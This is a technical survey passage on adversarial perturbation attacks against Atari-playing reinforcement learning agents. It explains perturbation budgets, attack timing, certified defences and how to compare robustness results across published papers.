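A per-frame budget doesn't limit how many frames the attacker may change. With a budget of 1/255 per frame, an attacker could change ten frames of a 1,000-frame game or all of them. Some researchers therefore also limit the number of attacked frames, or set one budget for the whole episode.

### Three ways to limit an attack

Let ηₜ be the perturbation at step t of an episode with T steps. The three limits are:

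- **Every frame:** ‖ηₜ‖ ≤ ε at each step, and the attacker may change all T frames.
- **A limited number of frames:** ‖ηₜ‖ ≤ ε at each step, and the attacker may change at most Γ frames.
- **One total for the episode:** √(‖η₁‖₂² + … + ‖η_T‖₂²) ≤ B, and the attacker chooses how much of B to use on each frame.

Most Atari evaluations attack every frame. The attack by He and colleagues uses earlier perturbations to compute the next one, but it still limits each frame's L2 norm separately. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* adapts the attack's strength to each state so that the agent can still obtain a chosen share of the reward at stake, but its experiments use a simulated running robot and no pixel inputs.

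If every frame has a perturbation with L2 norm r, the total for the episode is

B = √(T × r²) = r√T

Changing every pixel of an 84 by 84 frame by one gray level gives an L2 norm of 0.329, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. If all 1,000 frames of an episode are changed this way, the total L2 norm is 0.329 × √1,000 = 10.4. L1 norms add across frames, so T frames that each have an L1 norm of r have a total of rT. An L-infinity limit is the same for the episode as for a single frame, because the largest change in the episode is the largest change in any frame.

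A total of 10.4 also allows very different attacks, because the attacker can use it on fewer frames:

| Frames attacked, out of 1,000 | L2 norm per attacked frame | Equivalent change to every pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.329 | 1 gray level |
| 250 | 0.66 | 2 gray levels |
| 100 | 1.04 | 3.2 gray levels |
| 10 | 3.29 | 10 gray levels |
| 1 | 10.4 | 32 gray levels |

The attacker can also concentrate the change on a few pixels. Moving Pong's ball takes an L2 norm of about 1.2, so a total budget of 10.4 for the episode is enough to move it in (10.4/1.2)² = 75 frames. A limit of 0.329 on each frame is too small to move the ball in any frame.

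### Attacking every tenth frame

Kos and Song tested how often an attacker has to act, using an A3C agent that plays Pong from 42 by 42 frames. They first compared FGSM with random noise on every frame. The noise brightened each pixel by a random amount between 0 and a maximum. A maximum of 0.02 did little harm, while 0.05 severely reduced the agent's score. FGSM succeeded with far smaller perturbations. At ε = 0.001, its perturbation has an L2 norm of at most 0.042 per frame. Noise with a maximum of 0.02 typically has a norm of 0.48, more than ten times as large.

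They then kept ε at 0.001 and varied the schedule. They plot the returns without listing them, so the table describes the effect in words:

| Schedule | Frames changed per episode | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Every tenth frame, with clean frames in between | about 125 | weak |
| A new perturbation every tenth frame, reused in between | all | as strong as a new perturbation for each frame |
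| Only when the agent's value estimate exceeds 1.4 | about 120 | much stronger than every tenth frame |

An attacker can compute a perturbation once every ten frames and reuse it on the next nine because neighbouring frames look alike. This saves nine tenths of the gradient computations, but the attacker still changes every frame. Papers that describe an attack on "10 percent of frames" should therefore state whether the attacker computes a perturbation for only those frames or changes only those frames.

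Kos and Song attacked when A3C's value estimate, its rating of the current situation, was high, reasoning that the agent was then close to scoring. They computed this estimate from the clean frame. The guided attack had a greater effect than the attack at fixed intervals but changed about as many frames, so the difference must come from timing.

However, the value can be high even when the choice of action doesn't matter, such as when the agent is about to score whatever it does. If the agent will lose the point unless it moves up at once, the choice matters a great deal, but the value may be only moderate.

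### Attacking when the agent strongly prefers one action

Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measured the importance of the choice more directly. They define the attacker's problem with a limit of Γ attacked steps, but finding the best steps is impractical because an episode of L steps has 2ᴸ possible schedules. They use a simple rule instead, which is to attack whenever the agent's preference reaches a threshold β:

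c = (highest action probability) − (lowest action probability) ≥ β

For a DQN, the attacker applies a softmax to the Q-values and measures the preference as the highest probability minus the lowest. Q-values of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.0 give a preference of 0.67 − 0.09 = 0.58, while 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9 give only 0.07. With a threshold of 0.5, the attacker would perturb the first state but not the second. In Pong, the preference is high as the ball nears the paddle and low when the ball is far away.

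At each chosen step, the attack is designed to make the agent take its least preferred action. It uses Carlini and Wagner's optimization method to search for a small perturbation, and stops once the perturbation's L-infinity norm is below 0.007, or 1.8 gray levels. Lin and colleagues tested DQN and A3C agents on Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest, Qbert and Chopper Command. On average, attacking 25 percent of the steps reduced the return as much as attacking all of them.

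Lin and colleagues tried many thresholds, and 25 percent was the lowest rate that matched the full attack. An attacker who had to choose the threshold in advance might need to attack at more steps. The full attack may also have been stronger than necessary. If it already reduces an agent to the lowest possible score, a much weaker attack could do the same, even with poor timing. Kos and Song's comparison is better evidence for the value of timing because both of their schedules changed about the same number of frames.

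Thresholds aren't comparable between agents. If a DQN's Q-values all doubled, it would choose the same actions, but the preference in the example would rise from 0.58 to 0.85. A threshold also doesn't limit the number of attacked steps, since nobody knows how many steps will exceed it until the episode ends. An evaluator who wants a strict limit has to count the attacked steps and stop attacking at Γ.

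Lin and colleagues also used consecutive perturbations to steer an agent to a chosen state. A prediction network forecasts the frames that would follow different action sequences, and a planner picks the sequence that ends closest to the target. The attack perturbs the current frame so that the agent takes the first action, then plans again from the new state. In three of the five games, it reached targets up to 40 steps away more than 70 percent of the time. Random enemies made the forecasts less accurate in Seaquest and Chopper Command. The targets came from random play, so reaching one didn't necessarily lower the agent's score.

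### How few frames are enough

In some games, an attacker can succeed by changing far fewer than 25 percent of frames. *Minimalistic Attacks* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2019) limits both the pixels and the frames an attacker can change. The attacker doesn't know the network's weights, so it searches for damaging pixels by trying changes and observing the action probabilities. It selects frames by the entropy of those probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread.

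One study tested agents trained with four algorithms on six Atari games. In Breakout, changing just one pixel per attacked frame significantly reduced every agent's performance. Attacking only about 1 percent of frames defeated the DQN agent. Breakout may be an especially easy case, because the player has only five balls and can lose one through a single wrong move.

*Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports an attack that needs only one or two steps, but the attacker must know enough about the task to recognize serious damage. Another version trains a second agent to decide at each step whether to attack and which wrong action to induce. This second agent resembles PA-AD's director but can also choose not to attack. Limits on the number of attacked steps are still used outside Atari, for example in *Sharpening the Spear* (2025), which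 attacks driving agents.

If the perturbation of each attacked frame stays the same size, an episode's total L2 norm grows with the square root of the number of attacked frames. Attacking a quarter of the frames instead of all of them therefore halves the total, and attacking 1 percent reduces it to a tenth.

### Attacked frames and affected decisions

With a frame stack, the number of attacked frames can differ widely from the number of decisions they affect. Suppose an attacker perturbs only the newest frame, and each frame stays in the stack for four decisions. The table shows an episode of 1,000 decisions:

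| Schedule | Frames changed | Decisions based on at least one changed frame |
|---|---|---|
| Every fourth frame | 250 | 1,000 |
| One block of 250 consecutive frames | 250 | 253 |

Both attacks change 25 percent of the frames, but one affects every decision and the other only about a quarter of them. Lin and colleagues' definition avoids this difference because the attacker perturbs the whole input at an attacked step and leaves it clean at all other steps. This requires an attacker who can rewrite the agent's memory.

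The share of frames attacked also depends on the length of the episode. An agent that loses quickly plays fewer frames, so 100 attacked frames may be 10 percent of a normal game but 20 percent of the attacked one. Evaluators should report the number of attacked frames, their share of the attacked episode and the number of affected decisions.

### One perturbation from the opening frames

Xiao, Peng and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the computation further than Kos and Song did. Their attack leaves the first k frames clean, averages the gradients from those frames and adds the resulting perturbation to every later frame. It needs no recorded episode, unlike the universal masks of Tekgul and colleagues.

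The experiments tested DQN agents on Pong and the racing game Enduro, with L-infinity budgets of 0.005 and 0.01, or 1.3 and 2.6 gray levels. In one version, the attacker can't compute gradients directly and estimates them by making each pixel slightly brighter and slightly darker. This takes 2 × 7,056 = 14,112 queries to the network for each 84 by 84 frame. To save queries, the attack uses only the 20 percent of opening frames in which the Q-values vary most between actions.

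In Pong, k = 10 was enough for a strong attack, so computing the perturbation took only two frames and 28,224 queries. Estimating a new gradient for each of 1,000 frames would take 14 million queries. In Enduro, k = 160 worked better than 10 or 60, possibly because the scenery changes during the race, so a few early frames represent the rest less well.

Xiao and colleagues argue that frames with more varied Q-values are better targets. In their driving simulator, perturbations computed from such frames did more damage than those computed from frames with similar Q-values. But their proof assumes that a higher variance goes with a wider gap between the highest and lowest Q-values, which isn't always true. For example, Q-values of 1.2, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0 have a lower variance than 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0 (0.24 against 0.30) but a wider gap (1.2 against 1).

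### Saving budget for later frames

An attacker with one budget for the whole episode has to decide when to attack and how much of the budget to use each time. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* studies this problem with an L2 budget B. The attacker can change each frame only when it arrives, and the change stays in the frame stack, so each perturbation counts once towards the total.

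For DQN agents, the attack works as follows at each step:

1. It lists the actions whose Q-values on the clean input are at least a set amount below the best one. If there are none, it leaves the frame unchanged.
2. For each listed action, it runs PGD on the new frame and stops as soon as the agent would choose that action.
3. Among the actions it managed to induce within the remaining budget, it picks the one with the lowest clean Q-value. If it induced none, it again leaves the frame unchanged.
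4. It subtracts the cost and moves on to the next step.

If B is the budget for the whole episode, the remaining budget is √(B² − the sum of the squared L2 norms so far). With B = 1, a perturbation of size 0.6 leaves √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8. A second one, of size 0.48, leaves √(0.64 − 0.23) ≈ 0.64. Because the norms are squared, small perturbations use little of the budget, and the attacker could make 100 perturbations of size 0.1 but only one of size 1.

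The required gap in Q-values keeps the attacker from wasting budget on unimportant choices. The researchers tried gaps of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 in a one-point version of Pong and reported the most damaging result at each budget. But the attacker doesn't compare the harm an action would do with the budget needed to induce it. It may use nearly all its budget on an early frame to induce a slightly worse action, and have too little left when a small perturbation could make the agent lose the point. An attacker that plans ahead might therefore do more damage with the same budget.

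### What the episode guarantee covers

The defence in *Policy Smoothing* adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every new frame. If the agent wins a one-point game with probability at least p when nobody attacks, then under any attack with a total budget of B:

probability of winning ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For an agent that wins 95 percent of its games without an attack, the formula gives:

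| B/σ | Guaranteed probability of winning |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 87% |
| 1 | 74% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 3 | 9% |

The guarantee allows individual actions to change, and it holds even against an attacker who watches the game and adapts. Adaptive attackers are the hard part of the proof because the agent's actions can reveal something about the noise it received, which the attacker can use when choosing the next perturbation. Even so, the worst case is provably no worse than an attacker who uses the whole budget on one pixel of the first frame.

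In a game with more than two possible scores, the formula applies to the probability of reaching each score. Suppose an agent in a two-point game scores at least one point 95 percent of the time and two points 50 percent of the time, for an average of 1.45. With B = σ, these probabilities fall to no less than 74 and 16 percent, which guarantees an average of at least 0.90. The probabilities are estimated from 10,000 games with noise, so the guarantee holds with 95 percent confidence.

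The guarantee covers only small attacks by the standards of an ordinary evaluation. A one-point Pong game lasts about 100 steps, so changing every pixel by one gray level in each new frame gives a total ℓ2 norm of 0.329 × √100 = 3.29. To guarantee a 74 percent chance of winning against this attack, the agent would need to win 95 percent of its games under noise with σ = 3.29, which is more than three times the full range from black to white and would leave the game barely visible.

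The smoothed agents did much better under an actual attack than guaranteed. The researchers couldn't tell whether the guarantee was too conservative or the attack too weak. Smoothed agents are hard to attack because the attacker optimizes the average over many noise samples, while the agent acts on a single sample that the attacker can't predict.

The method also failed to give a useful guarantee for a full game of Pong, which ends when one side reaches 21 points. The formula allows for one perturbation affecting all later rewards, but in Pong each point is nearly independent of the one before. If an attacker needs an L2 budget of b to win one point, winning 21 takes b√21, or about 4.6b. The noise that the agent can tolerate doesn't grow with the number of points, so the method can't give a useful guarantee against the larger budget.

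## Comparing results from different papers

The drop in an agent's return under attack depends on all the choices described so far, so two papers can report very different drops for the same agent even if neither contains a mistake. Readers need to know which published figures they can compare and what to conclude when those figures disagree.

### Six checks

Before comparing two results, a reader can ask:

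1. Did both papers attack the same trained agent? If so, the returns without an attack should agree, apart from chance.
2. Did the agents play under the same conditions, with the same input frames, set of actions and limit on episode length?
3. Does one budget contain the other, once both are in the same norm and on the same pixel scale?
4. Did the attackers change the same share of frames?
5. Were the attacks similarly strong, judging by their aim, number of steps, step size and starting points?
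6. Is the gap larger than chance would produce?

Two results for the same agent, conditions and budget can't contradict each other. Each is only an upper limit on the agent's worst-case return, so the lower one is the better estimate.

Ranking two agents by robustness is hard because the one that lost fewer points may be more robust, or may have faced a weaker attack. The ranking is meaningful only if both agents faced the same attacks, or if the researchers searched hard for the most damaging attack on each.

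The first check takes a minute and catches a real problem. Oikarinen and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both tested SA-DQN and the RADIAL agents in BankHeist. These are the returns without an attack:

| Agent | Oikarinen and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN | 1,238 | 1,237 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 1,350 | 1,060 |
| RADIAL-A3C | 1,037 | 847 |

The SA-DQN scores agree, but both RADIAL agents scored about a fifth less in the tests by Sun and colleagues, far more than chance could explain. Wu and Vorobeychik mention two versions of RADIAL-DQN, so one group may have used the older version. This could also help explain why RADIAL-DQN's returns in RoadRunner at 3/255 differed so much between the two papers.

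### The main set-ups side by side

All the tests in this table attack every frame. Budgets and step sizes are on the 0–1 pixel scale:

| Paper | Input frames (84 × 84) | Norm and budget | Gradient steps | Step size | Episodes | Plus-minus figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 4 | L-infinity, L2 and L1; several, including 0.001 | 1 | whole budget | 10 | none |
| Zhang and colleagues, SA-DQN | 1 | L-infinity; 0.0039 | 10 or 50 | typically budget ÷ steps | 50 | standard deviation |
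| Oikarinen and colleagues, RADIAL | 1 | L-infinity; 0.0039, 0.0118, 0.0196 | 10 | not stated | 20 | standard error |
| Sun and colleagues, vanilla agents | 4 | L-infinity; 0.0002 to 0.005 | 1 for MinBest and PA-AD | whole budget | 1,000 | standard deviation |
| Sun and colleagues, published robust agents | 1 | L-infinity; 0.0039, 0.0118 | 30 | budget ÷ 10 | 50 | standard deviation |
| Wu and Vorobeychik | 1 | L-infinity; 0.0196 to 0.098 | 30, or 1 from a random start | 0.1 or 0.375 | 20 | standard error |

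The SA-DQN and RADIAL results at 1/255 (0.0039) are among the easiest to compare. Both agents take one frame as input, both attacks use ten steps, and Oikarinen and colleagues say they used the same evaluation method as SA-DQN. Wu and Vorobeychik start at 5/255 (0.0196), the largest budget in the RADIAL paper, so those two papers share only that budget.

Step sizes also need converting. At a budget of 5/255, a step of one tenth of the budget is about 0.002, and an absolute step of 0.1 is 51 times as large.

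### Papers from 2025 and 2026

Recent Atari papers differ more in what they limit. The table compares four of them with the common test that allows a change of 1/255 to every pixel of every frame:

| Paper | Norm | Budget (0–1 scale) | Budget applies to | Compared with 1/255 on every frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, 2025 | L-infinity | 1/255 | each frame | the same |
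| *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations*, 2025, PGD tests only | L-infinity | 1/255 and 15/255 | each frame | the same or larger |
| *CAMP in the Odyssey*, 2025 | L2 | 0.05 to 0.35 | the whole episode | too small to include it |
| He and colleagues, 2026 | L2 | 1.5, probably on this scale | each four-frame input | large enough to include it |

The infinity-error paper is the easiest to compare with older work. Under PGD, its BankHeist and Freeway returns for the PGD-trained version of SA-DQN are within about 4 percent of those that Zhang and colleagues measured, so results at 1/255 can be consistent across papers.

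The CAMP agents faced a much weaker attacker than the one in the common test. Its largest budget is enough to change each pixel by one gray level in only about one frame per episode. A small drop in return under this attacker is no evidence that the agent would do well in the common test.

The attack by He and colleagues has the opposite problem, because its budget is more than twice what it takes to change every value by 1/255. Their DQN lost every Pong game under this attack, but it might have done better if the attack had been limited to 1/255 per value.

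SHIFT, the main attack in the diffusion paper, has no norm budget, so a reader can't plot its return drops against budget.

### What the plus-minus figure means

A result such as 45,870 ± 1,380 can mean two things. If the second number is the standard deviation (SD), it describes how much single episodes vary. If it is the standard error (SE), it describes how far the average is likely to be from the one that endless testing would give. For n independent episodes:

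SE = SD / √n

Running more episodes leaves the standard deviation about the same but shrinks the standard error. The two are easy to confuse, as these returns for SA-DQN in RoadRunner without an attack show:

| Paper | Reported return | Episodes | SD | SE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oikarinen and colleagues | 45,870 ± 1,380 | 20 | 6,172 | 1,380 |
| Sun and colleagues | 46,440 ± 5,797 | 50 | 5,797 | 820 |

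The second result is the more precise of the two, although it looks four times less certain. The averages differ by 570 points, which is less than the standard error of that difference, √(1,380² + 820²) = 1,605, so the results agree.

As a rule of thumb, a gap of more than two standard errors of the difference is unlikely to be chance. The table applies this rule to a game in which single episodes have a standard deviation of 6,000 points, roughly as in RoadRunner:

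| Episodes per agent | SE of each average | Smallest gap that passes the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,897 | 5,367 |
| 20 | 1,342 | 3,795 |
| 50 | 849 | 2,400 |
| 1,000 | 190 | 537 |

Ten episodes are enough to show that an attack has an effect when it cuts an agent's usual return from 45,000 to zero, but a drop of only 5,000 points over ten episodes might be due to chance.

The formula is misleading when every episode ends the same way. If an agent wins 20 Pong games 21–0, its standard error is zero, but an agent that fails in 14 percent of games would still have about a 5 percent chance of winning 20 in a row. For 1,000 perfect games, the corresponding failure rate is 0.3 percent. If neither the agent nor the game has any randomness, every episode is identical, and running more of them adds no information.

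An average can also hide very uneven results. When Sun and colleagues ran MinQ against a DQN in RoadRunner, the average return was 5,765 with a standard deviation of 12,331. RoadRunner scores can't go below zero, so the agent must have scored little in most episodes and a lot in a few. An evaluator who ran only ten episodes could easily have missed the high scores.

### RADIAL-DQN in Pong: 21 or −17.7

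At a budget of 5/255, RADIAL-DQN scored 21.0 in Pong under the ten-step PGD attack of Oikarinen and colleagues, a return drop of 0. Wu and Vorobeychik report −17.7 for the same agent and budget under 30-step PGD, a drop of 92 percent.

The figure of −17.7 appears in the introduction to their paper, without a plus-minus figure, and their detailed Pong results start at 10/255. But the two papers contain enough information to narrow down the causes:

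| Possible cause | Evidence | Could it explain the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | The gap is 38.7 points, and the agent won all 20 games under ten-step PGD by 21–0 | No |
| Different weights | Wu and Vorobeychik used the released RADIAL agents, and the newer version where they mention two | Unlikely |
| Different game settings | They built on RADIAL's code and kept its limit of 10,000 steps per episode | Unlikely |
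| Different pixel scales | They note that RADIAL's DQN code computes gradients on the 0–1 scale, and adapted their step sizes to it | Unlikely |
| Different aims | Both attacks push the agent away from its preferred action | Unlikely |
| Number of steps | 10 against 30 | Possibly |
| Step size | Not stated against 0.1 | Possibly |

The results for BankHeist help to separate the last two causes. Both papers tested the same two agents there at 5/255, with 20 episodes each. The plus-minus figures are standard errors:

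| Agent | Ten-step PGD, Oikarinen and colleagues | Random-start FGSM, Wu and Vorobeychik | 30-step PGD, Wu and Vorobeychik |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN | 1,130 ± 29 | 1,154 ± 30 | 1,156 ± 6 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 1,183 ± 43 | 832 ± 34 | 761 ± 25 |

The three SA-DQN results agree within their standard errors. If the second group had used a harder version of the game or accidentally exceeded the budget, SA-DQN would probably have scored lower too.

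RADIAL-DQN lost far more reward in the second group's tests, and a single gradient step from a random start was enough to cause the larger loss. The extra steps therefore can't be the main cause of the difference in BankHeist. The remaining possible causes are the step size and the starting point.

Oikarinen and colleagues don't give their step size, but they followed the method of Zhang and colleagues, who typically divided the budget by the number of steps. If they did the same, each step was 0.002, and a pixel whose gradient changed sign during the attack would not have reached its limit. Wu and Vorobeychik used steps of at least 0.1, so a single step could move a pixel from one limit to the other.

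Large steps may also suit attacks on this agent because RADIAL trained it to withstand changes of up to 1/255. Its outputs should therefore vary little within that distance of the clean frame. One large step leaves this region immediately, but the first two small steps stay inside it, where the gradient may be a poor guide to what happens further out.

Step size is therefore the most likely cause in Pong too, but neither paper tests it directly. An evaluator could do so by attacking the released agent with 10 and 30 steps, each at step sizes of 0.002 and 0.1. Based on the timings in the section on gradient steps, the four runs together would take a little over an hour.

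Whatever the cause, RADIAL-DQN's worst-case return at 5/255 is no higher than −17.7, provided both groups tested the same agent. It beat SA-DQN by almost 41 points at this budget under ten-step PGD, but its return under the stronger attack is only about two points above the −19.75 that SA-DQN scored under ten-step PGD.

### A vanilla A3C agent against a vanilla A2C agent

Oikarinen and colleagues' vanilla A3C agent kept its perfect Pong score of 21 at a budget of 1/255. Sun and colleagues' vanilla A2C agent fell from 20 to −4 under MinBest at 0.0005, a budget nearly eight times smaller. Both results can be correct because the agents are different, but it is unclear why two closely related training methods produced such different agents.

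Other games make the picture less clear. The table gives return drops under PGD for the A3C agents and under MinBest for the A2C agents:

| Game | A3C at 0.0039 | A3C at 0.0118 | A2C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0% | 0% | 59% at 0.0005 |
| RoadRunner | 10% | 91% | 73% at 0.002 |
| BankHeist | 1% | 52% | 21% at 0.0039, 43% at 0.0118 |

The A2C agents were much more fragile than the A3C agents in Pong and RoadRunner. In BankHeist, the A3C agent did better at the smaller budget but slightly worse at the larger one.

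One difference is that the A3C agent takes a single frame, while the A2C agent takes a stack of four. If the loss had the same slope for every input, a budget of 0.0005 on four frames would raise it as much as 0.002 on one. But the A3C agent kept its Pong score under a budget of 0.0118, nearly six times 0.002. A vanilla DQN with a single frame lost every game at a smaller budget, 1/255, and FGSM at 0.001 badly hurt Kos and Song's A3C agent, which apparently took a single frame too. Stacking may contribute to the gap but probably doesn't explain most of it.

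Max-pooling is a more plausible explanation for the difference in results. The A3C network pools 2 by 2 areas after each of its four convolutional layers, while the A2C network has no pooling. Suppose the four values in one area are 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2. The output is 0.9, and small changes to the other three values don't affect it. An attacker has to lower both the 0.9 and the 0.7 to bring the output down to 0.6, but the gradient at the clean frame passes only through the 0.9. Pooling could therefore make the agent more robust, or it could just make the gradient less useful to the attacker.

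**The way the agents choose actions** also differs. The A3C agent always took its most probable action during testing, while the A2C agent sampled from its probabilities. If an attack lowers the probability of the right action from 0.95 to 0.60, the A3C agent still chooses it every time. The A2C agent chooses wrongly 40 percent of the time instead of 5 percent, so its score can start to fall at a smaller budget. Sampling can also help. If the right action's probability falls to 0.45 and another action becomes more probable, an agent that samples is still right 45 percent of the time, while one that always takes the most probable action is always wrong.

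The A3C agent was trained for 20 million steps and the A2C agent for 10 million frames. Oikarinen and colleagues also suggest that A3C agents recover better from occasional wrong actions because they sample their actions randomly during training. A2C agents do this too, so it explains why A3C differs from DQN better than it explains why A3C differs from A2C.

Surprisingly, the A2C agent lost more to one gradient step than the A3C agent did to ten. If the ten steps were as small as they seem to have been, they may have missed damaging perturbations of the A3C agent's input, as they apparently did with RADIAL-DQN.

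Pooling, sampling and a weak attack are the most plausible causes, and an evaluator could test the last two without training a new agent. They could let the A3C agent sample its actions under the same attack, and separately attack it with large steps from random starts. If the agent still scored 21, the next step would be to train several A2C agents with and without pooling, keeping everything else the same.

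### One trained agent or several

Running more episodes makes the figure for one agent more precise, but doesn't show how the next agent from the same training method would turn out. Wu and Vorobeychik trained three agents with each of their methods, and the results often varied widely. These are the lowest average returns under their attacks:

| Training method and test | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
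|---|---|---|---|
| RADIAL curriculum, Pong at 10/255 | −21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| RADIAL curriculum, Pong at 20/255 | −21.0 | −20.9 | 21.0 |
| Simple curriculum, Freeway at 10/255 | 22.0 | 26.2 | 0.0 |

In the top row, each agent's standard error over 20 episodes is 0.0, but the mean across the three agents is 7, with a standard error of 14. With only one trained agent, a paper could have reported either a perfect defence or a worthless one, with a standard error of zero in both cases.

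Each paper gives results for only one vanilla agent per game, so some of the gap between A3C and A2C could come from the random starting weights.

Results also depend on which agent researchers report. At 20/255, the best RADIAL-curriculum agent scored 21 in Pong and the median one scored −20.9. Wu and Vorobeychik ranked runs by a score that combines returns with and without an attack, and put the median run in their main table. For the simple curriculum, which increases the budget at every phase without choosing among several copies, they took the best agent from each run. This favors the simple curriculum, so their own method's advantage over it may be larger than reported.

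Huang and colleagues kept only the agents with the best clean scores. Their results therefore apply to agents that play well, which may be more or less vulnerable to attack than the ones they left out.

### A reporting checklist

| What to report | What readers can't conclude without it |
|---|---|
| The agent's weights and version | Whether two papers attacked the same agent |
| Input frames, action set and limit on episode length | Whether one agent resisted better or had an easier set-up |
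| Return without an attack | How much of its possible loss the agent suffered |
| Where the perturbation enters, and whether rounding follows | Whether an attacker who can alter only the screen could do the same |
| Norm, budget, pixel scale and number of input values | Whether one paper's budget contains the other's |
| Attack loss, steps, step size, starting point and restarts | Whether a high return reflects a robust agent or a failed attack |
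| Return under random noise of the same size | Whether computing the perturbation made any difference |
| How the agent chooses actions during the test | Whether the attack changed its preferred action or only its probabilities |
| Number and choice of attacked frames | How much perturbation the agent received in the whole episode |
| Number of episodes, and whether the plus-minus figure is an SD or an SE | Whether a gap between two returns is more than chance |
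| Number of trained agents and how the researchers chose among them | Whether the result applies to the training method or only to one agent |

Readers can sometimes infer a missing setting from the results. Wu and Vorobeychik note that RADIAL's PPO code computes gradients on the 0–255 pixel scale, and they converted one of their step sizes from 0.375 to 95.5 to match. They give the PGD step as 0.1 without stating the scale. If that meant 0.1 gray levels, 30 steps could move a pixel by at most 3 levels, and attacks at 10/255, 15/255 and 20/255 would all be the same. But the vanilla agent's average score on FruitBot's training levels fell from 2.40 to 0.73 and then to −0.72 at these budgets, with standard errors of about 0.2, so the steps must have been larger than 0.1 gray levels.

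Checking a score against the table it came from can also reveal discrepancies. In the main results of Oikarinen and colleagues, RADIAL-DQN scores 1,348 in BankHeist at 3/255 and 1,182.5 at 5/255. An appendix table that repeats the agent's results lists 1,348 under 5/255. A reader who saw only the appendix would think that the larger budget barely lowered the agent's score.
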